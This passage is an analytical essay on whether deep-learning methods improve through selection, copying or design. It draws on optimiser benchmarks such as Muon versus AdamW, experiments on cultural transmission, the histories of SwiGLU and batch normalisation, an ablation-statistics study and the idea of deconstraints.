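$$\hat{L}(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta.$$

The constants $\alpha$, $B$ and $\beta$ come from AdamW's runs. If a rival optimizer reaches some error after 10 billion tokens and, according to the curve, AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

| Optimiser | Claimed speed-up over AdamW | Measured by Wen and colleagues |
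|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | no significant gain below 0.5 billion parameters |
| MARS | 2× | under 1.2× on average for optimisers that treat weights singly |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | under 1.2× on average for optimisers that treat weights singly |
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3× in smaller models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Soap | 1.4× | about 1.3× in smaller models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |

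Much of the difference came from weak baselines. Several papers had borrowed AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, for models of about 100 million parameters. Changing one of those settings, the maximum step size, made AdamW up to twice as fast. Soap's original paper had searched for good AdamW settings independently, and its claim was closest to the measured value. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in training, as the schedule reduces the step size, so the one that is ahead halfway through may not be the better one at the end.

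Using the same settings for every optimiser would not have been fair either. Lion, another rival, worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best with about 0.1. Someone who tests a new optimiser with the old one's settings will underrate it. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that such mismatched settings could explain why the advantage of Muon and Soap seemed to shrink in larger models. They tuned each optimiser on a model of 190 million parameters, then derived rules for adjusting the settings for larger models. With these rules, the speed-up stayed near 1.4 up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon's speed-up fell below 1.1.

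Small mistakes in tuning have such large effects because error falls slowly as computation $C$ grows. If the error $L$ is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is now the rate of that fall, a small relative change in error corresponds to a relative change in computation $1/\alpha$ times as large. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of $\alpha$ as low as 0.05 for language models. At that value, a 2 per cent difference in error corresponds to a difference of about 40 per cent in computation, which is as large as the advantage they found for Muon.

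Hardware affects the ranking too. A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues had found that MARS and another optimiser, AdEMAMix, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. They used 128 Google chips, which work efficiently only with batches above 400,000 tokens. The other group apparently used between one and eight Nvidia chips and did its most careful tuning with batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer. MARS and AdEMAMix smooth out the noise in small batches, so they helped more there. If this explanation is right, each team found a good optimiser for its own hardware.

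Which optimiser wins can depend on whether they are compared by data or by training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on small language and image models. Muon won every comparison at equal amounts of data. When measured by training time, it won on images but lost on language, because the standard version of Muon spent more than half the training time on its own calculations. Wen and colleagues note that a good implementation can reduce this kind of overhead to under 10 per cent. AdamW already has mature implementations, so part of its lead on language may be due to its age.

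AdamW was easier to use in the same benchmark. With only one setting, picked at random from a fixed list, the expected shortfall from the best result was 13.7 per cent for Muon and 7.5 per cent for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues, however, call Muon the easiest to tune of the optimisers they tested, but anyone who follows their scaling rules has already done much of the tuning.

Exaggerated claims did not get most of the rival optimisers adopted. When Wen and colleagues wrote their comparison, language-model developers had largely ignored the new optimisers, with the notable exception of the team behind Kimi K2, which used a variant of Muon. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 have since adopted Muon too. Muon is one of the few candidates whose advantage survived careful tuning, so its adoption is what we would expect if selection worked.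 But three adoptions are not much evidence, and they may not be independent. A paper from the Kimi team was a source of the claim that Muon doubles efficiency, so the later developers may have been following a prestigious example.

Results from larger models strengthen the case for Muon. Wen and colleagues had extrapolated that it would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), it matched or beat AdamW on models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, though these models use only 3 billion and 8 billion parameters per token. Muon also kept improving as batches grew, while AdamW did not, so it may have an advantage on the largest computing clusters.

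Developers normally fine-tune a language model before anyone uses it. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports that with enough initial training data, AdamW gives better results than Muon after fine-tuning, and that this reversal comes at a lower ratio of data to parameters as models get larger. If researchers select optimisers by the model's error at the end of initial training, they could therefore choose the wrong one for the finished product.

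### Can copying preserve the best algorithm?

These cases show that people can copy the wrong thing, but they don't show whether copying can preserve a method that is hard to find and hard to teach. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues tested this in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), with 3,450 participants in 20 populations over 12 generations. Each participant saw six images with a hidden order and compared them in pairs. If a pair was in the wrong order, the images swapped places. Participants earned more for establishing the full order with fewer comparisons.

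The first generation worked alone. Later participants watched up to three people from the previous generation before trying the task, and left a demonstration and a written description for the next. In ten of the populations, they could see their potential teachers' scores when choosing whom to watch, while in the other ten they could not. Each population in one group shared its first generation with a population in the other, so neither group started with better ideas.

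Participants rediscovered several known sorting algorithms. Selection sort compares the first image with each of the others, then the second with each of those after it, and so on. It is easy to describe and always takes 15 comparisons for six images. Gnome sort compares neighbouring images and moves an image back one place at a time until a pair doesn't swap, then returns to where it left off. It can finish in as few as five comparisons, but it is harder to learn because each move depends on the result of the last comparison. Of 150 participants who worked alone, 26 used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort.

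When participants could not see scores, selection sort dominated nine of ten populations by the last four generations. When they could, gnome sort dominated eight of ten, and more than half the participants were using it by the last two generations. Average scores in the last four generations were 0.51 when scores were visible and 0.43 when they were not, compared with 0.33 for people working alone.

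Gnome sort spread even though teaching it often failed. About 65 per cent of those who learned from a high scorer did not become high scorers themselves. In terms of Price's equation, transmission worked against the better algorithm, as it did against elaborate songs in Nettle's third simulation. Here, though, enough people sought out good teachers to outweigh the losses. In a follow-up experiment, demonstrations passed on the complex algorithms better than written descriptions did, which fits the advantage that working code has over the text of a paper.

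An earlier experiment shows what can happen when people have no choice of teacher. Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, had participants design virtual arrowheads in chains of ten, each person starting from a brief look at the previous person's design. They used a separate group of 250 to find the shape that people drifted towards when they merely reproduced what they had seen. Their model predicts that the average design $\theta$ will settle at

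$$\mu + b(\theta^* - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the intuitive shape, $\theta^*$ is the best shape and $b$ lies between 0 and 1. So the chains should stop at a compromise between the two. The 1,000 participants who tried to improve their arrowheads behaved accordingly. They averaged 950 points when the best shape was close to the intuitive one and 856 when it was furthest away, and the chains stopped improving after the third generation. The problem had a single smooth peak, so there was no false summit to trap them.

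Together the experiments make a reasonable case that a community can keep difficult, unintuitive methods if its members can see what works and choose whom to copy. Deep learning meets these conditions only partly. A participant's score in the sorting task depended on little besides the method and how carefully they used it, while a benchmark score also depends on tuning, data and hardware. Participants had a reason to give helpful demonstrations and none to exaggerate their results, but researchers' careers depend on their results. Trying a teacher's method took minutes, whereas checking a claim about a large language model can take a cluster of expensive chips.

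No one in the experiment had to sort more than six images, so they could hardly have noticed the difference between a slow algorithm and a fast one. Selection sort needs $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ items, or about 500 billion for a million items. Gnome sort would need roughly half as many if the items began in random order. Merge sort, a standard method that divides the list into halves, needs about 20 million. Researchers who test an optimiser on small models likewise risk missing differences that only appear in larger ones, and few of them can afford to repeat the test at that size.

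## Are new algorithms designed or found by trial?

Copying and selection can only work on the algorithms that people propose. In biology, new variants come from mutation, which is random in the sense that mutations do not arise because the organism would benefit from them. Researchers, by contrast, change algorithms for a reason. Someone who replaces tanh with ReLU expects the network to train better. Bill Benzon, who blogs at New Savanna, calls this difference the standard objection to the idea of cultural evolution.

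Kaznatcheev and Kording themselves raise the objection that researchers design new algorithms. They joke that a frustrated reader may see a competitor's paper as a random jumble of earlier work, but concede that no researcher sees their own work that way.

### What intentions predict

Benzon doubts that intentions matter as much as the objection assumes. Musicians and film producers do everything they can to please an audience, and most of them fail. He cites Arthur De Vany's study of Hollywood to argue that a film's director, actors and their past records do not predict its box-office results. After three or four weeks most films fade and a few take off. Benzon suspects that deep learning is similar, and has the impression that GPT-3's performance surprised even the people who built it.

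Benzon also asks how designers can tell which of their changes helped. If engineers alter a car's engine, transmission, tyres and body all at once and the car gets faster, they can't tell which change was responsible. Researchers have the same problem when they publish several changes without an ablation.

Kaznatcheev replied in the comments that he and Kording had only been presenting a critic's view. Their own answer comes from developmental biology, where random changes to a description can have results that are far from random. If someone chooses a network's number of layers by rolling dice, training then adjusts every weight to suit that number, so the result is usually a working model of some kind. Kaznatcheev agreed that success can be hard to predict, but added that the films in cinemas are not a random sample of possible films, because nobody makes the hopeless ones.

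Benzon then proposed talking about unpredictability instead of randomness. In his idealised account of the film business, one idea in ten survives each of the four stages between the pitch and the cinema, so one pitch in 10,000 becomes a film. A film that fails at first can also succeed later. Disney's *Fantasia* flopped in 1941 and first earned a profit in 1969.

Kaznatcheev's argument shows that a blind change can look purposeful, but it gives no reason to think that researchers' changes are blind. Benzon's argument is more useful because it suggests measuring how well an inventor's reasons predict success. If they had no predictive value, the population would evolve much as if the changes were random, however carefully each author had thought. There would be no failures for selection to remove if the reasons predicted success perfectly.

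The MATLAB contests suggest that new algorithms are partly designed and partly found by trial. Only about 6 per cent of entries beat the current leader, though every contestant presumably wanted a better score. But if contestants had changed characters in the leader's program at random, most of the results would not have run at all. Contestants' intentions therefore helped them avoid nonsense much more than they helped them find improvements.

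### How much is left for selection

Cultural evolution does not require random variation. Mesoudi lists both guided variation and random invention as sources of new cultural traits, and both can operate together with selection. However, the more guided variation contributes to progress, the less of that progress is explained by selection.

Suppose ten groups each modify the same algorithm. The average new version scores one point higher than the original, and the best scores four points higher. If everyone then copies the best, one point of the gain came from modification and three from selection. If the groups had made random changes, the average version might have scored two points lower than the original, and selection would have had to add six points to reach the same result. Price's equation divides change between transmission and selection in much the same way.

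Mesoudi expects the balance between reshaping and selection to vary by subject. Where people share strong intuitions, they tend to reshape what they learn in the same direction. In one experiment, people learned random names for colours and passed them along chains of learners, and the names drifted towards a scheme found in many real languages. Where people have no useful intuitions, selection matters more. Mesoudi attributes glassmaking and musical instruments, for example, to accidental inventions that people kept because they proved useful.

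By that rule, selection should matter a great deal in deep learning, since nobody has reliable intuitions about a function with billions of adjustable weights. But researchers can also use mathematics, or run experiments before they publish. A researcher who tries fifty variants and publishes the best has carried out selection in private, though readers of the paper see what looks like one well-judged modification. How much selection explains therefore depends partly on whether we count unpublished attempts.

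### Improvement without understanding

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a technology can improve when nobody understands it. Students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the settings and speeds from the previous person's last two attempts.

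Two things determine the wheel's speed. Weights close to the axle make it easier to spin, and an off-centre balance point can give it a better start. In the chains that passed on only settings and speeds, the average speed on the final attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour in the first generation to about 146 in the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154. Participants then predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The fifth generation did no better than the first, with about 4.5 correct answers out of ten.

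In another set of chains, participants also passed on a written theory, but the wheels got faster at about the same rate. Most inherited theories covered one of the two principles or neither. People who inherited a theory about one principle mainly tried settings that fitted it, and understood the other principle less well. A popular but incomplete explanation of a neural network could narrow what researchers try in the same way.

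In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon objected that the test of understanding had three options, one of which, "no difference", was always wrong. Participants who assumed that all three answers were equally common might have chosen it about a third of the time. The researchers built their own wheel, wrote new tests without that option, and found that understanding did rise along with speed. The flaw would have lowered scores in every generation, so it could have made an improvement in the original experiment harder to detect, but it is less clear that it could have hidden one completely.

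*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the experiment, run in Gothenburg with 90 participants. It reproduced the gain in speed, and the researchers graded everyone's written theory from 0 to 4. Over the first four generations the grade rose by about 0.4 per generation, and better theories went with faster wheels. Some of the rise in grades may be inherited text, because each participant after the first had read the previous person's theory. Scores on the comparison test were related to neither theory grades nor wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels and then had to compare them.

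So understanding can grow alongside a technology, but neither of the later experiments establishes that understanding was necessary for the wheels to improve. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, still accepts that selective copying of successful solutions is enough for improvement. Participants did not search blindly, though. Högberg and colleagues noticed that theirs favoured sensible positions for the weights, as the Lille participants had.

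Understanding may matter more when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique without knowing why it works often cannot adapt it to new materials or a new task. The researchers who borrowed GPT-3's AdamW settings for models more than a thousand times smaller had this problem.

### Two successes without an accepted explanation

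Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy gave a reason for batch normalisation when they introduced it in 2015. They observed that each layer of a network learns from inputs that keep changing, because the layers before it are learning too. They called this internal covariate shift and argued that it slowed training. Their method rescales the values in each batch so that the next layer gets inputs with a steadier average and spread.

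Batch normalisation spread widely, but its original rationale, that it reduces internal covariate shift, did not last. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found no link between the gain in performance and any reduction in the shift, and in one sense the method might not reduce the shift at all. They proposed that the method instead makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, which makes each training step more dependable. Several other kinds of normalisation had a similar effect, and some had a stronger one. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that the method also helps by separating the length of a set of weights from its direction, so that training can adjust the two independently.

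*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook that Lipton co-wrote, calls batch normalisation indispensable but says that its original motivation does not seem to be a valid explanation. It adds that this explanation deserves no more criticism than the thousands of equally vague claims that appear every year.

Ioffe and Szegedy certainly designed batch normalization. They identified a problem and built a method to solve it, though the method seems to have succeeded for a different reason. Their intention still helped, because trying to control a network's internal values led them to work on a part of the network where improvement was possible. But people kept the method because their networks trained better with it, not because of the theory behind it.

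SwiGLU is a clearer case of trial, because its author gave no reason for it. It replaces part of the feed-forward block, the section of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. The usual block multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and applies an activation function $\phi$. A gated linear unit, or GLU, also multiplies the input by a second matrix $P$, and then multiplies the two results number by number:

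$$(Px) \odot \phi(Wx).$$

If $Px$ is (2, 3) and $\phi(Wx)$ is (0, 1), the result is (0, 3). $\phi(Wx)$ acts as a gate that controls how much of $Px$ gets through. In SwiGLU, $\phi$ is Swish, which multiplies a number by a value between 0 and 1 that increases with the number.

SwiGLU combines gated linear units, which Yann Dauphin and colleagues had already used in language models, with Swish, an activation function found by automated search in 2017. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer combined gates with several activation functions. He offered no explanation for the resulting improvement and credited it to divine benevolence. According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), SwiGLU and the similar GEGLU did better than the usual blocks, and the developers of the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen language models then adopted SwiGLU.

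Drift is an unlikely explanation for this success, because gating helped again when other people tested it. Narang and colleagues compared versions of a transformer with the same number of parameters and amount of computation. GEGLU lowered the final error from 1.865 to 1.807, and gating with ReLU lowered it to 1.832. Swish without a gate left it at 1.865. Nearly all the benefit therefore seems to come from the gate, although the test covered only one size of model.

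A theoretical explanation is now taking shape. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, studied how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. They collected these influences in a matrix and calculated its condition number, $\kappa$, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. This is roughly the gap between the patterns that the network learns fastest and slowest. After $t$ steps the training error $L_t$ satisfies

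$$L_t \leq \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t L_0.$$

The guaranteed improvement per step is 1 per cent when $\kappa = 100$ and 10 per cent when $\kappa = 10$. For a two-layer ReLU network trained on $n$ random inputs of $d$ numbers each, Lyu and colleagues show that gating reduces $\kappa$ from the order of $n/d$ to the order of $n/d^2$. In their experiments, gated networks also learned faster, but the gap between training error and error on new data was about the same as in ungated networks.

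The proof relies on simplifications that do not hold in a large language model, including random inputs and only two layers. Even if its explanation is right, it came six years after Shazeer's paper, so it cannot be why developers adopted SwiGLU. In August 2026, researchers were still testing whether SwiGLU needs one of its basic features, a gate that keeps growing for large positive inputs.

### Where the reasoning came first

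Researchers worked out some parts of the training recipe mathematically. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio calculated how large a network's random starting weights should be. If each unit adds up $n$ weighted inputs, and the weights have variance $\sigma^2$, then each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by about $n\sigma^2$, ignoring the effect of the activation function. With 100 inputs and a weight variance of 0.04, that factor is 4, so after ten layers the signal's variance has grown about a million times. Weights that are too small make the signal fade instead.

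A variance of $1/n$ keeps the signal steady. But training also sends error signals backwards through the network, and the number of units can differ from layer to layer, so Glorot and Bengio chose a compromise:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}},$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs of a layer. When ReLU became popular, the rule needed changing because ReLU turns about half the values into zero. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues showed that a variance of $2/n$ makes up for the loss. They could calculate the factor of two, because they knew why the original rule worked.

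DeepMind designed Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, from measurement more than from theory. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted curves to the results. They concluded that developers with more computation should increase model size and training text in equal proportion, and the common standard of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from this work. They built Chinchilla to this rule, and it outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation.

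Hoffmann and colleagues also worked by trial, but they planned the trials in advance and drew a general rule from them. An influential 2020 OpenAI study had also fitted curves to many training runs, and it advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed, and traced part of the disagreement to the earlier study's use of the same step-size schedule for training runs of different lengths. For about two years, many developers had followed guidance that was wrong even though it was based on careful measurement.

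A good theory does not guarantee a useful algorithm either. SELU's inventors derived this activation function from a proof that it would keep signals stable in simple networks. In Narang and colleagues' comparison, SELU raised the transformer's error from 1.865 to 1.967. Transformers already contain normalisation layers that keep signals stable, so they probably didn't need SELU's stabilising effect.

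### What happens when parts are removed

These cases are famous, so we can't use them to estimate how common each kind of invention is. In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026), the independent researcher Spiro compared the effects of 935 ablation experiments, collected from 161 publications dated 2014 to 2024, with the effects of mutations in living things.

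Spiro gathered 140 of the experiments by hand from landmark papers. The other 795 came from an automated process. It began with 49 searches that found 3,040 papers, kept 164 that scored highly on relevant keywords, and used the language model Claude Sonnet to extract the results from them. The effect of each change was

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{changed score} - \text{original score}}{|\text{original score}|}.$$

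If removing a component lowers accuracy from 80 to 76 per cent, $\Delta$ is −0.05. Spiro discarded five entries with effects larger than 5 in either direction as probable extraction errors. The main analysis covers the 568 experiments that removed a whole component, because these most resemble experiments that disable a gene. Removing the component hurt performance in 68 per cent of cases, made little difference in 19 per cent and helped in 13 per cent. Most effects were small, but very large ones were much more common than in a bell curve, and they were mostly harmful.

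Spiro compared this distribution with published results for eight viruses, cells, animals and plants. Five of them appear here:

| | Harmful | Beneficial | Distance in shape | Distance in proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI components | 68% | 13% | – | – |
| Virus φ6 | 72% | 4% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Virus VSV | 69% | 4% | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Yeast | 60% | 3% | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Fruit fly | 52% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.32 |
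| Human | 55% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The distance in shape is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions after rescaling both to the same average and spread. The distance in proportions compares the shares of harmful, neutral and beneficial changes. AI is closest to the fruit fly on one measure and to a virus on the other. Spiro concludes that the shape of the distribution depends on which designs are possible, regardless of whether they are found by engineers or by blind mutation. On this view, AI's larger share of beneficial changes measures the advantage of searching on purpose.

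That last inference does not follow from ablations. Researchers normally remove a component to check what it contributes, not to improve the model. If 13 per cent of removals improve the model, then 13 per cent of the tested components were making it worse, which is no sign of skilful design. To measure the benefit of intention, one would need to know what share of attempted improvements worked, counting the attempts that researchers abandoned.

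The large share of harmful removals is not surprising either. Researchers run ablations on parts they chose to keep, usually to show that each one helps, and they have good reason to drop harmful parts before publishing. Most changes to living organisms also do harm, because selection has already removed many harmful traits. But we should expect the same of any machine that someone has already improved, whether by selection or by calculation.

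The beneficial cases raise a problem with the data, because all of them come from entries that the language model extracted and none from the 140 that Spiro collected by hand. Spiro explains that the hand-collected entries were all removals, while the automated search also found helpful substitutions. But the 13 per cent figure counts only removals. If the 568 removals include all 140 hand-collected ones, about 17 per cent of the other 428 must have helped, compared with none of the 140. Landmark papers may contain fewer useless parts. The extraction may also have mishandled measures such as error rates, for which a lower number is better. When a removal raises the error from 20 to 22, the formula gives +0.10, which looks like an improvement unless someone reverses the sign.

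The biological data are weaker than the table suggests. Individual mutations have been measured for only two of the eight organisms, so Spiro generated artificial samples from published summaries. The close match with the fruit fly is with one of these samples. Spiro acknowledges this and puts more weight on the proportions and on $\beta$, a number that describes the shape of the distribution of harmful effects. Spiro says the AI value of $\beta$, 0.65, falls within a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but it is slightly above that range.

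Similar distributions can also have different causes. Spiro asks whether removing random parts from a Boeing 737 would give the same pattern, and cites evidence that the effects of deliberate changes to ordinary software do have a lopsided distribution with extreme cases. The shape could therefore be a general property of things made of many parts. Spiro accepts this, and bases the case for evolution on several other patterns that appear alongside it.

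One claim is that larger changes do more harm, as they do in biology. Removing a component was harmful in 68 per cent of cases, and changing a numerical setting in 51 per cent. But replacing a component with a simpler one, which Spiro ranks between these two in size, was harmful in 72 per cent. The distributions of effects were similar in vision, language and audio, which Spiro takes as a sign that they do not depend on the task. They could also be similar because researchers in all three fields run ablations for the same reason.

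Convergence is the repeated appearance of the same solution in separate lineages, like eyes in different animals. Spiro lists 14 traits that different groups invented three to five times in different applications, including attention, normalisation and gating. Under a stricter rule that allowed no shared authors, those three still had four origins each. The counts are hard to interpret because researchers read each other's papers, and Spiro calls them upper bounds. The claim that convergence is about 50,000 times more intense in AI than in biology depends on dividing by about 20 research groups for AI and by millions of species for biology.

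Spiro also reports that changes become more likely to do harm as a lineage matures. Mamba, a newer family of architectures, should therefore have had more changes that made no difference, but it had slightly fewer overall, and all 23 removals did harm. Spiro calls the prediction partly confirmed because six of ten changes to Mamba's settings had little effect. An earlier version of the dataset showed a significant difference between older and newer architectures, but the difference disappeared when Spiro added more experiments.

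The remaining evidence is a catalogue of 125 named architectures from 2012 to 2024. New ones appeared in bursts, with 16 in 2017 and 19 in 2021, and spread from vision to language and then to audio and mixed media. Spiro compares this to how groups of animals diversify into new habitats. The yearly numbers varied by 53 per cent of their average, which is less than the 79 per cent for early trilobites and the 219 per cent for mammals after the dinosaurs, although Spiro describes it as between the two.

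The running total of architectures in the catalogue follows an S-shaped curve almost perfectly, but running totals can only rise, and smooth curves often fit them well. New architectures also need time to become known, which could make recent growth look slower than it was. If the curve is right, the catalogue will level off at about 142 architectures, with only about 17 added after 2024.

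## Why might invention have become easier?

Evolution is usually slow, so Kaznatcheev and Kording have to explain why deep learning improved so much in so few years. They answer that workable new algorithms became easier to invent because the field kept finding ways to stop one change from breaking everything else. They take this idea from evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how the development of organisms affects their evolution.

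### How one part can follow another

Cells that need oxygen send out signals, and blood vessels grow in response, so genes do not have to specify the position of every vessel. A mutation that lengthens an animal's leg therefore doesn't need a second mutation to supply the leg with blood. Kaznatcheev and Kording call such a mechanism a deconstraint, because it lets one part adjust automatically when another part changes.

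Suppose, for example, that an algorithm has two settings with ten possible values each, and works only when the two are equal. If it starts from a working pair such as (4, 4), each setting can be changed in nine ways, and all 18 of these single changes fail. Of the 81 ways to change both settings at once, only 9 work. If a mechanism makes the second setting copy the first, only the first has to be chosen, and all nine alternatives work.

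If a third setting also had to match, only 9 of 729 triple changes would work. But these odds apply to someone who changes settings blindly. A researcher who knows that two settings must match will change both, so a deconstraint helps most with links that nobody has noticed or that are tedious to satisfy by hand. It also gives selection more candidates that run, but doesn't make any of the nine alternatives better than the original.

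### Weights, settings and gradients

Kaznatcheev and Kording use "development" to mean every step between the description of an algorithm and the trained model, and they find deconstraints at three levels of it.

The most familiar level is training. A small change to an ordinary program can easily make it useless. A neural network's output changes gradually as its weights change, so a slightly wrong weight usually makes the result only slightly worse. Backpropagation works backwards from the output to calculate how the error would change with each weight, and training adjusts all the weights accordingly. If a researcher adds a layer, the old weights no longer fit, but training finds new ones.

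The next level is the choice of settings, such as the step size or the number of units. Researchers used to pick these by hand. A hyperparameter optimiser picks them by training the network with different values and keeping the best. This deconstraint is far from complete, because every trial requires a training run, and methods that try to avoid the trials do not yet perform quite as well. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free* (2025) reports that the best methods for choosing the step size automatically still did slightly worse than a similarly prepared variant of AdamW. Another attempt, Automatic Gradient Descent, calculates its steps from the architecture. *architecture aware optimisation train imagenet and more*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that it trained networks of two to fifty layers with no settings to tune, and that it matched tuned versions of older optimisers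 where its inventors compared them.

The lowest level comes before the algorithm has seen any data. When Kording built neural networks in 2002, he wrote code to calculate the error and more code to calculate its gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. He had to derive the gradient by hand. For a single weight $w$, an input $x$ and a desired output $y$, the squared error is $(wx-y)^2$ and its gradient is $2x(wx-y)$. Switching to the fourth power meant also changing the gradient to $4x(wx-y)^3$, and in a real network the formulas are much longer. When Kaznatcheev built a network in 2022, he wrote only the code for the error. The software library PyTorch derived the gradient by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to each operation in turn.

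Automatic differentiation best matches the two-settings example because the gradient follows the error exactly, leaving the researcher nothing to coordinate. But the levels are not entirely separate, since modern software uses automatic differentiation to do backpropagation.

### Do the inventions loosen what they are supposed to?

Kaznatcheev and Kording list nine pairs of parts that once had to match, each with an invention that they think loosened the link:

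| Parts that had to match | What lets them adjust |
|---|---|
| Architecture and learning rule | Gradient descent |
| Calculation and its gradient | Automatic differentiation |
| Network and its settings | Hyperparameter optimisation |
| Complexity and size of the gradient | Residual connections |
| Step sizes of different weights | Adam |
| Network design and division of work among chips | Transformers |
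| Network and starting weights | Principled initialisation |
| Data and preprocessing | Batch normalisation |
| Step size and batch size | Principled step-size rules |

They support each entry with a citation but do not test it. Later work on several of the entries mostly finds that the link weakened but did not disappear.

Residual connections let people add layers without the training signal fading. As the signal passes back through the network, each layer multiplies it by the layer's slope. With a slope of 0.1, ten layers reduce it to a ten-billionth of its original size. A residual connection adds the layer's input to its output, which raises the slope to 1.1, so ten layers increase the signal to only 2.6 times its original size. But this works reliably only if nothing alters the signal that bypasses the layer. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) describes language models in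 which some layers apply normalisation after the addition, which alters the bypassing signal too. With a step size of 0.0003, AdamW could train a model with a quarter of its layers arranged this way, but not one with half. With a step size of 0.0001, it could train one with three-quarters, though with much worse results. Neither step size worked when all the layers were arranged this way. So a network's depth, the position of its normalisation and the step size still have to suit one another.

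The mathematical case for including Adam is stronger. Adam divides the recent average gradient of each weight by the typical size of that weight's gradients. *Understanding Adam and AdamW through Proximal Updates, Scale-Freeness, and Relaxed Smoothness* calls such a method scale-free. If one weight's gradients all become ten times larger, its updates stay practically the same. Consider an error of $\tfrac{1}{2}(100a^2 + b^2)$, where $a$ and $b$ are two weights. Ordinary gradient descent needs a step size below 0.02, or $a$ will overshoot further each time. At 0.01 it reduces $b$ by only 1 per cent per step. The paper shows that a scale-free method takes exactly the same path as it would on $\tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$, where the same step size suits both weights.

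That result requires each steep direction to line up with a single weight. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that Adam does worse than plain gradient descent on simple random problems, which generally lack this alignment, but better on transformers. It concludes that an optimiser's behaviour usually depends on special structure in neural networks. So the freedom Adam gives researchers is limited to networks that happen to suit it.

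Adam also created a link between the gradients and the penalty that people often add to pull large weights towards zero. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* explains that Adam also divides this pull by the size of the gradients, so weights with large gradients get less of it. AdamW fixed this by applying the pull separately. Even so, Wen and colleagues found that AdamW's best step size, warm-up period, weight decay and batch size all shifted with the size of the model or the amount of data, while for Muon only the best step size shifted.

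Batch normalisation is supposed to let researchers prepare data less carefully, because it rescales the numbers inside the network. Why it helps is disputed, but Orabona treats it as the field's main method for keeping the parts of a network on a similar scale. He cites evidence that AdamW has no advantage over Adam in networks with batch normalisation, and reports that scale-free updates are correlated with better results in networks without it. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) argues mathematically that a normalisation layer acts like a second round of Adam's rescaling. If so, two of the nine inventions partly do the same job, and we can't simply add their benefits. Batch normalisation also makes the output for one example depend on the others in its batch, so the network's behaviour depends on the batch size.

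### Did this speed up the field?

Kaznatcheev and Kording suggest that deconstraints may be one reason innovation accelerated. They say that anyone who built models both before and after these inventions can attest to the difference. That is good evidence that building a model became easier, but it doesn't measure how much faster the field moved as a result.

Their claim makes testable predictions. After a deconstraint spreads, a larger share of modified algorithms should train successfully, and the increase should be concentrated in the kinds of change that the deconstraint makes easier. Automatic differentiation, for example, should have led to many more new error functions and types of layer, but had little effect on how people clean their data. Research groups that adopted it early should have made faster progress than similar groups that did not. Kaznatcheev and Kording make none of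 these comparisons.

A count of new ideas per year would not be enough to show deconstraint. If 5 per cent of ideas work and the number of researchers grows tenfold, the field gets ten times as many working ideas even without deconstraint. Growth in computing power and shared code over the same period could also have raised the count. The date when a group adopted PyTorch would be a poor test of the effect of automatic differentiation, because the library also supplied ready-made layers and fast code for graphics chips.

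In slides for a talk, the optimisation researcher Frederik Kunstner (2026) describes a simpler way for invention to speed up. People take an existing method, make a small change, run a benchmark and share the result. This cycle can get faster even if each change is as likely to fail as before, because each failure takes less time and effort. In the two-settings example, someone who could test all 81 double changes overnight would hardly need a mechanism to link the settings.

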